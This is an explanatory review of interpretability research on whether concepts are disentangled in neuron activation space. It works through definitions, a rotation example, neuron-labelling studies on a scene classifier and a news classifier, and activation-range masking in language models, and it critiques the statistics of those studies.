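# Can concepts be disentangled in neuron activation space? Separability and shared neurons in concept analysis

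## What it means for concepts to be disentangled

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which calculates a list of numbers from the list before it. Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what those numbers represent, including concepts such as a crosswalk in a photograph or the topic of a news story. Concepts are "disentangled" if a researcher can tell their traces in the numbers apart, and "entangled" if not. The difference matters to anyone who wants to monitor a concept inside a network or remove it, because trying to do so with an entangled concept also picks up or alters other concepts.

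According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of generative models, the field has no commonly accepted definition of disentanglement. Two people using different definitions can therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about the same network.

### One small classifier

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet50V2, a standard image network, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, highways, kitchens and streets. It sorted 86.46% of the validation images correctly. A layer near its output has 64 neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Every photograph therefore produces a row of 64 activations.

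Those 64 numbers can serve as coordinates in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer. Each photograph is a single point in this space. As in two dimensions, points have distances between them, and a flat boundary can divide the space into two sides.

A concept is a category that a person can name and use to label inputs, such as "crosswalk". The training used only the names of the ten scenes, so any trace of crosswalks in the 64 numbers was a by-product of learning to recognise scenes. Dalal and colleagues looked for these traces one neuron at a time. For neuron 1, their method produced the candidate label "crosswalk", which they checked on new pictures from a Google Images search. The neuron was activated by 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the pictures retrieved with other labels. Its mean activation was 4.17 on a further 47 crosswalk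 pictures, compared with 0.67 on the other pictures.

It is unclear what counts as "activated". The 2023 paper sets the threshold at 8.72, which is 80% of the neuron's maximum, and reports that 43 of the 47 pictures exceeded it. If so, the mean activation across the 47 pictures would be at least about 7.98, but it was 4.17. The follow-up, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), gives the same percentages without the threshold, so the percentages most likely count any activation above zero. A threshold that low makes a neuron appear to respond to more things than a high one would.

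Researchers can also look for a concept using all 64 neurons together. They train a probe, a classifier that uses activations to tell whether the concept is present. A probe is linear if its boundary is flat. In the follow-up, Dalal and colleagues trained probes for 69 concepts on this layer and tested them on unseen images. Linear probes averaged 91.54% accuracy and probes with curved boundaries averaged 91.50%, so allowing the boundary to curve did not improve average accuracy. A flat boundary also defines a concept direction, perpendicular to the boundary, and an activation's position along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present.

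A probe doesn't change the network, so its success doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers use ablation, replacing chosen activations with zero or an average value and measuring how performance changes. In the scene classifier, one would set neuron 1 to zero for every photograph and count the streets the classifier now gets wrong, then count the kitchens it gets wrong to check whether the ablation also affects other concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on language models. Masking the neurons most responsive to one concept also reduced performance on other concepts.

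### Four senses of "disentangled"

The most demanding sense gives each concept its own neuron. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write it as a constraint,

$$\text{Signal}(c, \text{neuron}) = \text{Signal}(c, l),$$

which requires that everything layer *l* carries about concept *c* pass through one neuron. In their ideal network a "lamp" neuron activates if and only if the picture contains information about lamps. A real network can miss this ideal in two ways. A neuron may respond to other things besides its concept, as neuron 1 does. Or several neurons may carry the same concept: when Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the labelling procedure on a second scene classifier, six different neurons ended up with the label "snowy mountain".

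Separability is a much weaker condition. It requires only that some boundary in activation space separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and a probe is the natural test. Rudin and colleagues warn against reading too much into a successful probe, because a network can classify every concept correctly while the activations for different concepts remain correlated. For example, beds and lamps tend to appear in the same rooms, so a probe for beds could score well by detecting lamps, then make mistakes in a furniture warehouse where the two are stored apart.

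A third definition, clean reading, rules out that failure. It requires that one fixed calculation recover each concept's strength in the input, whatever the other concepts' strengths. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) defines two versions. A representation is "abstract" if it encodes each factor linearly and along approximately perpendicular directions, so that a linear map can decode each factor regardless of the rest. It is "disentangled" if the encoding is perpendicular, linear or not. Neither version requires the directions to line up with neurons, and the paper argues that researchers who insist on alignment will overlook factors that a linear decoder could isolate. The opposing convention is long established in machine learning. The 2023 survey adopts a definition from Locatello and colleagues that requires each factor to align with its own coordinate.

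Finally, there is independent change, which concerns what happens when somebody intervenes. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) calls a set of variables disentangled if, for each variable $G_i$ and any set $G_I$ of the others,

$$p(G_i \mid C, do(G_I \leftarrow g')) = p(G_i \mid C).$$

Here *do* means forcing the other variables to take new values rather than just observing them, and *C* stands for the variables' common causes. Correlated variables can pass this test. The type of room makes beds and lamps occur together, but carrying the lamp out of a bedroom doesn't move the bed. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) applies a similar idea to the representation itself. It divides the space into parts, each of which may span many neurons, so that each kind of change in the world (such as moving or recolouring an object) affects only its own part.

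The evidence so far suggests that being able to read a concept cleanly from activations does not guarantee that it can be changed independently of other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), concepts looked largely disentangled on correlational measures, but steering, which pushes the activations towards one concept, often had significant effects on many others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish reading from changing for the same reason when they grade claims about what a network represents on six levels. An accurate reading of a value supports a level-two claim, while a level-five claim needs an intervention that changes behaviour through the pathway in question.

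### A rotation with numbers

Two neurons and two concepts are enough to show how these senses differ. Suppose a layer stores "bed" along the direction (1, 0) and "lamp" along (0, 1). A picture with bed strength 3 and lamp strength 1 has activations (3, 1), so each neuron's activation gives the strength of one concept. Rotating everything by 45 degrees, an example that Shi and colleagues also use, changes the direction for "bed" to (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for "lamp" to (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded.

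| Picture | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| Bed only, strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Lamp only, strength 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both, strength 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Bed 3, lamp 1 | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

The rotated neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because no concept has its own neuron any more. The second neuron outputs 0.71 for either a bed or a lamp. The first outputs zero when both are present, just as it would for an empty room.

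The rotation loses no information, however. A concept's reading is the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction, calculated by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For the last picture in the table, the "bed" reading is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1 + 2 = 3, and the "lamp" reading is −1 + 2 = 1. Both readings are exact, and they stay exact at any strength because the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so neither concept affects the other's reading. The concepts also remain separable, since a straight line at a "bed" reading of 0.5 still divides pictures with a bed of strength 1 or more from pictures with none.

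Whether two concepts can be changed independently depends on what one edits. Adding (0.71, 0.71) to the activations of the last picture raises the "bed" reading from 3 to 4 and leaves "lamp" at 1. Ablating the first neuron instead moves the point to (0, 2.83), which lowers "bed" to 2 and raises "lamp" to 2, although the layer stores the two concepts in orthogonal directions. Ablating a neuron can thus produce side effects that an edit along the concept direction would avoid. Even that edit controls the readings only in this layer. Later layers may combine beds and lamps to recognise a bedroom, and the readings here do not show how those layers will respond to the edited activations.

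Some layers of a trained network are more likely to look like this than others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) predicts mixed axes wherever nothing in training favors lining concepts up with them, as in the residual stream, the running total of activations that the layers of a language model read from and add to. Inside most layers, though, a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron's value separately, which can distort concepts that are mixed across neurons. The common function ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It changes the rotated picture of a lamp from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), so the two readings become 0.5 for "lamp" and 0.5 for "bed", even though the picture contains no bed.

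### Shared, polysemantic and superposed

Researchers often find neurons like the rotated ones in real networks, and they use three related terms to describe what they find. A shared neuron responds to two or more concepts, by some stated criterion. A polysemantic neuron is a shared neuron whose concepts seem unrelated. Concepts are in superposition when a layer stores them along overlapping directions but they can still be read from it, typically because there are more concepts than neurons in the layer.

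Authors do not keep to these boundaries. Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept, whereas *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the word only for neurons that fire for many unrelated features. More neurons will count as polysemantic under the first definition.

A neuron that responds to several concepts is not necessarily polysemantic, because the concepts may be related. The crosswalk neuron also activated for some pictures retrieved under "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", all things found on a street, and Dalal and colleagues conjecture that other road elements triggered it. It also activated for 48% of pictures retrieved under "bushes, bush". That case is less clear, since bushes grow beside roads but also in places with no road. Rudin and colleagues show a neuron from earlier work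 that activates strongly for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. They call the two concepts unrelated, and most people would agree, though a sceptic could reply that a table and a temple both have a flat top resting on a row of uprights. Since people judge which concepts are unrelated, some neurons may look polysemantic only because nobody has thought of the right concept.

Polysemanticity does not imply superposition either. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions. The concept directions must overlap, meaning that their dot products are not zero, and a single decoder must recover every value to within a stated tolerance. If the rotation used two unrelated concepts instead of "bed" and "lamp", both neurons would become polysemantic but the directions would stay perpendicular, so the overlap condition would fail and there would be no superposition.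 Polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with spare capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a 2024 result showing this, and Haider and colleagues explain that a network's random initial weights can happen to place a neuron near several concepts at once.

Superposition does imply that some neurons are shared. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two or more of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and *Understanding AI from the Inside* both conclude that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but this counting argument shows only that some neuron is shared, and the concepts sharing it might be related. Not every neuron has to be shared. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies small artificial networks, found polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning in the same layer. Superposition also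 doesn't require a concept to be spread over many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes an imaginary case in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, and each feature uses only one neuron.

### Where the views part

Researchers look for separate concepts in three places. Dalal and colleagues and Sen Sarma and colleagues, overlapping teams around Pascal Hitzler at Kansas State University, look in single neurons. In the second classifier, new pictures confirmed a label for 32 of the 64 neurons. Haider and colleagues accept that most neurons are shared and look within each neuron's range of activation. They find that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of that range. Others look across many neurons together. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) took a polysemantic neuron in the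 image network InceptionV3 and grouped the pictures that activated it most by their position in activation space. This produced two directions, each with one recognisable meaning and neither aligned with the neuron. A sparse autoencoder also searches across many neurons, but without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, and its units are called latents.

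They also differ over why neurons are shared. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that concepts share neurons because a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, and *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) repeats this explanation. Concepts may instead share a neuron because they have something in common, as Dalal and colleagues suggest for the crosswalk neuron that also responds to roads. Or the measurement may be at fault. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that most strongly activate random directions in activation space, and found coherent patterns in them about as often as they did for trained neurons.

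## The view that single neurons stand for nameable concepts

Much of this view's appeal is that it gives researchers a finite list of things to examine. A layer of 64 neurons has infinitely many directions but only 64 axes, one for each neuron. Concepts might also be expected to line up with these axes because functions like ReLU can distort concepts that are mixed across neurons, so training may favour giving a concept its own neuron.

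### Matching neurons to parts of a picture

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labeled neurons automatically. They combined several image collections in which people had marked the pixels that show each object, part or material, which gave them 1,197 concepts to test. For every neuron and every concept, they measured how much the image regions that activate the neuron overlap with those that show the concept.

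The neurons they scored are convolutional: each one applies the same calculation at every position in the image, so it outputs a grid of activations instead of a single number. To score neuron *k*, Bau and colleagues first found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the grid to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Then they compared it with $L_c(x)$, the region that shows concept *c*, dividing the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either:

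$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because two regions of the same total size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Some neurons scored above the cut-off for several concepts, but the researchers kept only the best match for each neuron, so their counts do not measure how many neurons are shared between concepts.

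Raters mostly accepted the automatic labels in the later layers. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image network trained to recognise places, they agreed with an existing human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

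In their more important experiment, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes as in the example with beds and lamps, but they applied a random rotation to all 256 axes of AlexNet's fifth layer at once. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If nameable concepts lay along most directions, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the original neurons, though different ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

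This is good evidence that the neurons in these layers are better places to look for concepts than random directions, since the neurons and the rotated directions carry the same information. It doesn't show that each neuron stands for only one concept. A fifth of the count remained after the rotation, so a random direction can sometimes match a concept too.

### Finding labels by logical search

Network Dissection can use only the concepts that somebody has marked in images. Dalal and colleagues used a much larger pool of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia's category system. Their method, Concept Induction, uses automated reasoning to search for a description that fits one set of examples but not another. It needs a list of the objects in each image, but not their outlines.

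The concepts assigned to a neuron depend heavily on the choice of example images. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this work, counted an image as a positive example if it reached half of the neuron's maximum activation, and collected the words from the top 50 descriptions. For one neuron this produced 15 words, including "chair", "floor", "ceiling" and "window", which would apply to almost any room. The later studies use stricter examples and keep only the top description or, in one case, the top three.

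Neuron 1 of the scene classifier, the "crosswalk" neuron, shows how the later procedure works:

1. The researchers run 1,370 images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, through the network. The highest activation of neuron 1 is 10.90.
2. Images that reach at least 80% of this maximum (8.72) form the positive set *P*. Images at or below 20% (2.18) form the negative set *N*. The search ignores everything in between.
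3. A program links each object in an image to the Wikipedia class with the same name.
4. A search program called ECII looks for descriptions that fit the images in *P* but not those in *N*. A description can combine two classes, as in "mountain, bushes", which requires both.
5. ECII ranks the descriptions by coverage,

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|},$$

where $Z_1$ contains the positive images that fit description *E* and $Z_2$ contains the negative images that do not.

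"Crosswalk" was the top label for neuron 1, with a coverage of 0.994. But even a poor label can have high coverage when negative images far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive images and 990 negative ones, a description that fits no image would score 0.99. The real scores barely separate good labels from bad, because every active neuron's top label scored above 0.96. "Paper towels, jar" scored 0.999 for neuron 60, yet when Dalal and colleagues later retrieved 87 new pictures with that label, none activated the neuron.

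The evidence for the labels therefore comes mainly from the test on new pictures. The researchers search Google Images for each label, run 80% of the results through the network, and call the label confirmed if at least 80% of those pictures activate the neuron. "Crosswalk" passes, with 88.7% of its pictures activating neuron 1. The pictures are noisy (an early search for "edifice" returned photographs of a watch with that name), and the crosswalk pictures shown as failing to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. The test confirmed the labels of 20 of the other 50, but only 19 of those labels are distinct because two neurons are both labelled "skyscraper".

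Dalal and colleagues used the remaining fifth of the pictures for a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether those with the label rank higher than the rest. Nineteen of the 20 neurons passed at the 5% level, most of them by a wide margin. The "building" neuron failed because it activated for 81% of building pictures and 73% of the others. They report that 19 distinct labels passed, but removing "building" from the 19 confirmed labels leaves 18.

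### Crosswalk or street scene?

Dalal and colleagues compared their labels with those from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from 20,000 common English words. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure how well each word matches the images that activate a neuron. The other method used GPT-4, a large language model, to identify what distinguished the positive images from the negative ones, based on lists of the objects in each set. The researchers also trained probes on the whole layer for the concepts each method produced.

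| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that passed the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Label for neuron 1 | crosswalk | restaurants | street scene |
| Pictures with that label that activate neuron 1 | 88.7% | 32.1% | 92.1% |
| Other pictures that activate neuron 1 | 28.9% | 33.9% | 29.9% |
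| Concepts with a probe | 69 | 22 | 21 |
| Mean probe accuracy, flat boundary | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Mean probe accuracy, curved boundary | 91.5% | 92.6% | 88.9% |

Dalal and colleagues judge Concept Induction the best of the three methods because it gives more distinct labels. GPT-4 labelled more neurons successfully, but it used broad terms such as "bathroom" and "kitchen" that repeat the names of the scenes the network was trained to recognise.

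That could be a fault in GPT-4's labels or a fact about the neurons. "Street scene" fits neuron 1 about as well as "crosswalk" does, and "street" is one of the ten scenes. Almost every picture of a crosswalk is also a picture of a street, so neuron 1 may respond to streets in general. Comparing streets with and without crosswalks would help settle this. The same doubt applies to other neurons. Neuron 3 has the label "night table", and 90.4% of night table pictures activate it. But ECII's second choice was "pillow", and 98.2% of pillow pictures activate the neuron, so a confirmed label may not be the best description.

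The probe results count against the single-neuron view. Concept Induction labeled neuron 20 "fire hydrant", but only 5.7% of fire hydrant pictures activate it, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. A linear probe on all 64 neurons detects fire hydrants in unseen pictures with 92.5% accuracy. The layer evidently distinguishes fire hydrant pictures from others, but not through neuron 20.

The difference in probe accuracy between Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant with either kind of boundary. Dalal and colleagues also compare Concept Induction's 22 most accurate probes, which average 96.0%, with all 22 of CLIP-Dissect's, which average well below that. But the 22 from Concept Induction are only the best third of its list, and almost any list would look better after the same selection.

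### Neurons that activate for other pictures

A label can be confirmed no matter how often its neuron activates for pictures of other things. For example, neuron 43 is labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road. It activates for 95.5% of the pictures retrieved with that label, but also for 85.0% of the pictures retrieved with other labels. A label picked at random would probably pass the 80% test on this neuron.

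Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) take up this weakness in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They tested the top three labels for each neuron, and for some neurons more than one label passed. Neuron 43 activates for central reservations and for 99.4% of pictures of mountains. Neuron 54, one of the "skyscraper" neurons, activates for 91.2% of pictures of hedges. By the confirmation test these are shared neurons, and the concepts don't look closely related. But both neurons also activate for most other pictures, so this is weak evidence that either one represents two particular concepts.

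Their main remedy is to raise the activation threshold. They measured how often each neuron activates for non-target pictures, which lack the concept in the neuron's label. They first counted any activation above zero, then only activations above 20%, 40% or 60% of the neuron's maximum. Strong activations were much more specific than weak ones. As the threshold rises, the rate for non-target pictures falls from 28.2% to 6.8%, 1.5% and 0.5% for neuron 1, and from 85.0% to 58.0%, 19.7% and 2.9% for neuron 43.

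A higher threshold also misses more of the pictures that do show the concept, but the study's tables don't show how many, because they give the target rate only for activations above zero. The earlier results allow a rough check. On the 47 crosswalk pictures in the Mann–Whitney test, neuron 1 had a median activation of 4.13. If its maximum is still 10.90, the 40% threshold is 4.36, so the neuron would rarely give a false alarm but would miss more than half of those pictures.

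The other remedy is to combine neurons. Sixty-four neurons form about $2^{64}$ possible groups, far too many to test, so the researchers tried only groups whose members have related labels. They required every neuron in a group to activate at once. "Skyscraper" gives the clearest example:

| Neurons that must all activate | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
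| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring more neurons to activate together removes false alarms faster than it removes skyscrapers, at least up to three neurons. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 activate for 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of other pictures. If their errors were independent, all three would activate together for about 20% of those pictures. The actual figure is 29.1%, so the neurons tend to respond to the same wrong pictures, which limits the gain from combining them. If it takes three or four neurons to identify a skyscraper reliably, the concept belongs to a region of activation space where several activations are high rather than to a single axis, which weakens the claim that single neurons stand for nameable concepts.

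Dalal and colleagues call the non-target rate an "error margin", and they interpret it too generously. At the 20% threshold, neuron 62, labeled "buffet", activates for 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron activates this strongly, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them. It will also activate for about 123 of the other 990 pictures, so more than 90% of its detections will be wrong.

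The rates also depend on which pictures the researchers use. They recalculated them on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying people to add missing labels. For each of 33 labels and four thresholds, they tested whether the rate was higher on Google pictures than on ADE20K, which would make the Google figure a safe upper estimate. Of the 132 tests, 72 were significant. Some of these results are hard to explain. The study lists crosswalks as confirmed at the 40% threshold, although the non-target rate was 1.5% on Google pictures and 9.8% on ADE20K. Of the 23 labels confirmed at the 60% threshold, 11 also had higher rates on ADE20K. For the confirmed labels taken together at that threshold, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.058, but the main text puts it below 0.05.

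Neuron 1 may make more errors on ADE20K because it responds to streets in general, if that set contains more streets without crosswalks than the Google set does. Whatever the cause, a false-alarm rate measured on one set of pictures is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Labels for a news classifier

The same group has since tried the approach on text. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to sort news stories into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It sorted 90% of the test stories correctly. Its last hidden layer also has 64 neurons. For each neuron, the researchers again used texts that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples and texts that activated it to at most 20% as negative ones.

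Instead of using logical search this time, they picked out the words most distinctive of each neuron's positive texts, removed those also common in the negative texts, and matched the rest to nouns in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Eleven neurons never activated or produced no usable nouns. For each of the other 53, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the concepts in the neuron's label and 20 that did not. In a first test on half of the sentences, 31 neurons activated for at least 80% of their target sentences. On the other half, 25 of the 31 reached that level again and 23 also passed a Mann–Whitney test.

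These neurons look more selective than those in the image network. In the second test, between 10% and 40% of non-target sentences activated them, under a stricter criterion that counted only activations above 80% of the maximum. But their labels are much less varied. Seven of the 25 neurons have a label made up of "Iraq", "Gaza Strip" and "Baghdad". Another seven have labels about games and leagues, six about software, three about companies, and two about space. These groups correspond closely to the network's four output topics, with software and space both falling under science and technology. The neurons may have learned only the topics, in which case the narrower words in their labels reflect the news stories in the collection more than any finer concepts in the network.

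Twenty of the 25 neurons have a z-score of −3.78. With ten sentences in each group, that is the value for perfect separation, where every target sentence activates the neuron more strongly than every non-target sentence. But for 15 of those 20 neurons, the study reports at least one target sentence below the activation threshold and at least one non-target sentence above it. These results can't both be true of the same sentences, so the tests deserve less weight than their p-values suggest.

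### Random directions and unimportant neurons

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as individual neurons. If so, the labels show only that people can find a concept in most directions in activation space, and a neuron is no better than any other direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a similar result in 2021 for the language model BERT. They also found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest different concepts in different collections of text.

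The rotation experiment is the best reply to Szegedy and colleagues, whose claim Bau and colleagues had in mind when they designed it. People can often find something in common among a handful of images. Network Dissection leaves less room for this because it labels a direction only if the direction matches regions that somebody marked in advance. By that measure, random directions did far worse than neurons. The results for BERT may still be correct, because whether concepts line up with neurons could well differ between an image network and a language model, or between layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron and layers that do not.

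Concept Induction partly answers this by testing its labels on new pictures from a different source, where a pattern that appeared by chance in the first set would usually fail. This protection is weak for neurons like neuron 43 that activate for nearly everything. A firmer answer would come from rotating the 64 axes, labelling the rotated axes in the same way, and counting how many labels hold for the new pictures.

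Another objection is that a neuron can have an accurate label without being important to the network. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from trained image networks and found that a neuron's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much accuracy the network lost without it. Neurons with no clear meaning could matter more than highly selective ones.

Defenders of single-neuron labels can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A neuron that helps only with streets can be crucial for streets but barely change the average over many scenes. Removing a neuron may also have little effect because other neurons duplicate it. If neuron 22 were removed from the scene classifier, neurons 54 and 63 would still respond to skyscrapers. These replies explain how a selective neuron could matter, but they don't show that any particular one does. Das and colleagues conclude that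 the concepts that activate their neurons influence the network's output, but they measured only activations. To support that conclusion, they would have to ablate the "software" neurons and see whether the network starts to misclassify technology stories.

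## The view that one neuron separates concepts by how strongly it fires

In the scene classifier, strong activations were much more specific to a concept than weak ones, so how strongly a neuron fires carries information. Some researchers go further and argue that, although most neurons respond to several concepts, each concept produces its own range of activation. For example, a neuron might output about 2 for sports stories and about 5 for business stories, and anyone who knew both ranges could tell the topic from the neuron's output.

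### Ranges in language models

Haider and colleagues looked for such ranges in four language models. They used versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 further trained on the classification tasks, and gave Llama-3.2-3B a few examples in its prompt instead. The texts included news stories on four topics (AG News), encyclopedia entries in 14 classes (DBpedia), messages expressing six emotions, and positive and negative film reviews. The neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, mostly near the end of each model. In GPT-2 and Llama, they recorded the neurons just before the model output the name of the class.

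Different concepts often shared neurons. In GPT-2, the 30% of neurons with the highest mean absolute activation for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the equivalent set for negative reviews. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%.

Haider and colleagues found that each neuron's activations for a given concept roughly follow a normal distribution. In Llama, the cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one for 91% of neurons on DBpedia and for more than 99% on the other collections.

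A neuron's activations can form a bell curve for each concept without separating the concepts, because the curves can overlap. Nearly 99% of the neurons in GPT-2's third layer pass the test for bell curves, yet the concepts overlap substantially in the early layers. Distinct ranges begin to form around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers and move further apart after that.

Near the end of the model, overlap varies from neuron to neuron. In the six Llama neurons that Haider and colleagues plotted, the activation ranges overlapped least where the neuron responded strongly and most where it responded weakly. But a strong response doesn't guarantee separate ranges. GPT-2's neurons 480 and 675 both rank in the top 5% for all four news topics, yet only neuron 480 has partly separate ranges for the topics, while neuron 675 has the same range for all of them.

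The researchers describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, but their own measurements support this much better for BERT than for Llama. They calculated the overlap for pairs of concepts within each collection, using a statistic based on how often an activation from one concept exceeds an activation from the other:

| Model | Collection | Overlaps below 25% | Overlaps above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
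| BERT | DBpedia | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT | AG News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama | DBpedia | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama | AG News | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

Llama, the only model here without extra training on these classes, has the least distinct ranges, as one would expect if training on the labels separates them. When Haider and colleagues pooled the three collections, the share of Llama's overlaps above 75% fell to 18%. But pooling added pairs such as a news topic and an emotion, which are easier to tell apart because their prompts and type of text differ as well as the concepts.

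The researchers also compared texts from different parts of the same activation range. In Llama, neuron 1525 has a range for science and technology stories. Texts near the middle of it were about computer chips, while texts near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription prices for Wi-Fi. The topic seems to change gradually as activation rises. However, another language model identified these themes, and the researchers had told it the class labels and each text's position in the range, which may have led it to find the expected pattern.

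*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* gives less support to the idea of separate activation ranges. In it, Pichat and colleagues summarise their earlier work on the first two layers of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest average activation and grouped them by meaning. The groups overlapped along the neuron's activation range, and only the very highest activations came from tokens with more similar meanings. This doesn't contradict the results for later layers, since Haider and colleagues also found heavy overlap early in GPT-2, but it suggests that concepts have separate ranges only in some layers.

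### Masking a range instead of a neuron

If a model uses these ranges, removing only the activations in one concept's range should damage that concept and spare the others. For a neuron whose activations for a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Haider and colleagues defined the range as

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

which covers about 99% of a normal distribution. They set activations inside the range to zero and left the rest alone. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero whatever their activation. Both methods acted on the half of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to the target concept, or 30% of Llama's. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

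| Model and collection | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

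Range masking removed the target concept about as well as masking whole neurons, and it did less harm to the other concepts. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with range masking for AG News and to 12.8 with whole-neuron masking.

These results are weaker evidence for separate ranges than they seem. Masking a range that covers 99% of the target's activations removes almost everything that masking the whole neuron would remove from target texts, so the two methods were bound to affect the target similarly. Range masking also leaves some activations for other concepts untouched, so it would usually harm them less even if the ranges overlapped a great deal. The informative result is how much harm remains. It is small in GPT-2, but in Llama the other concepts still lost between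 48 and 66 points, so their activations must often fall inside the target's range.

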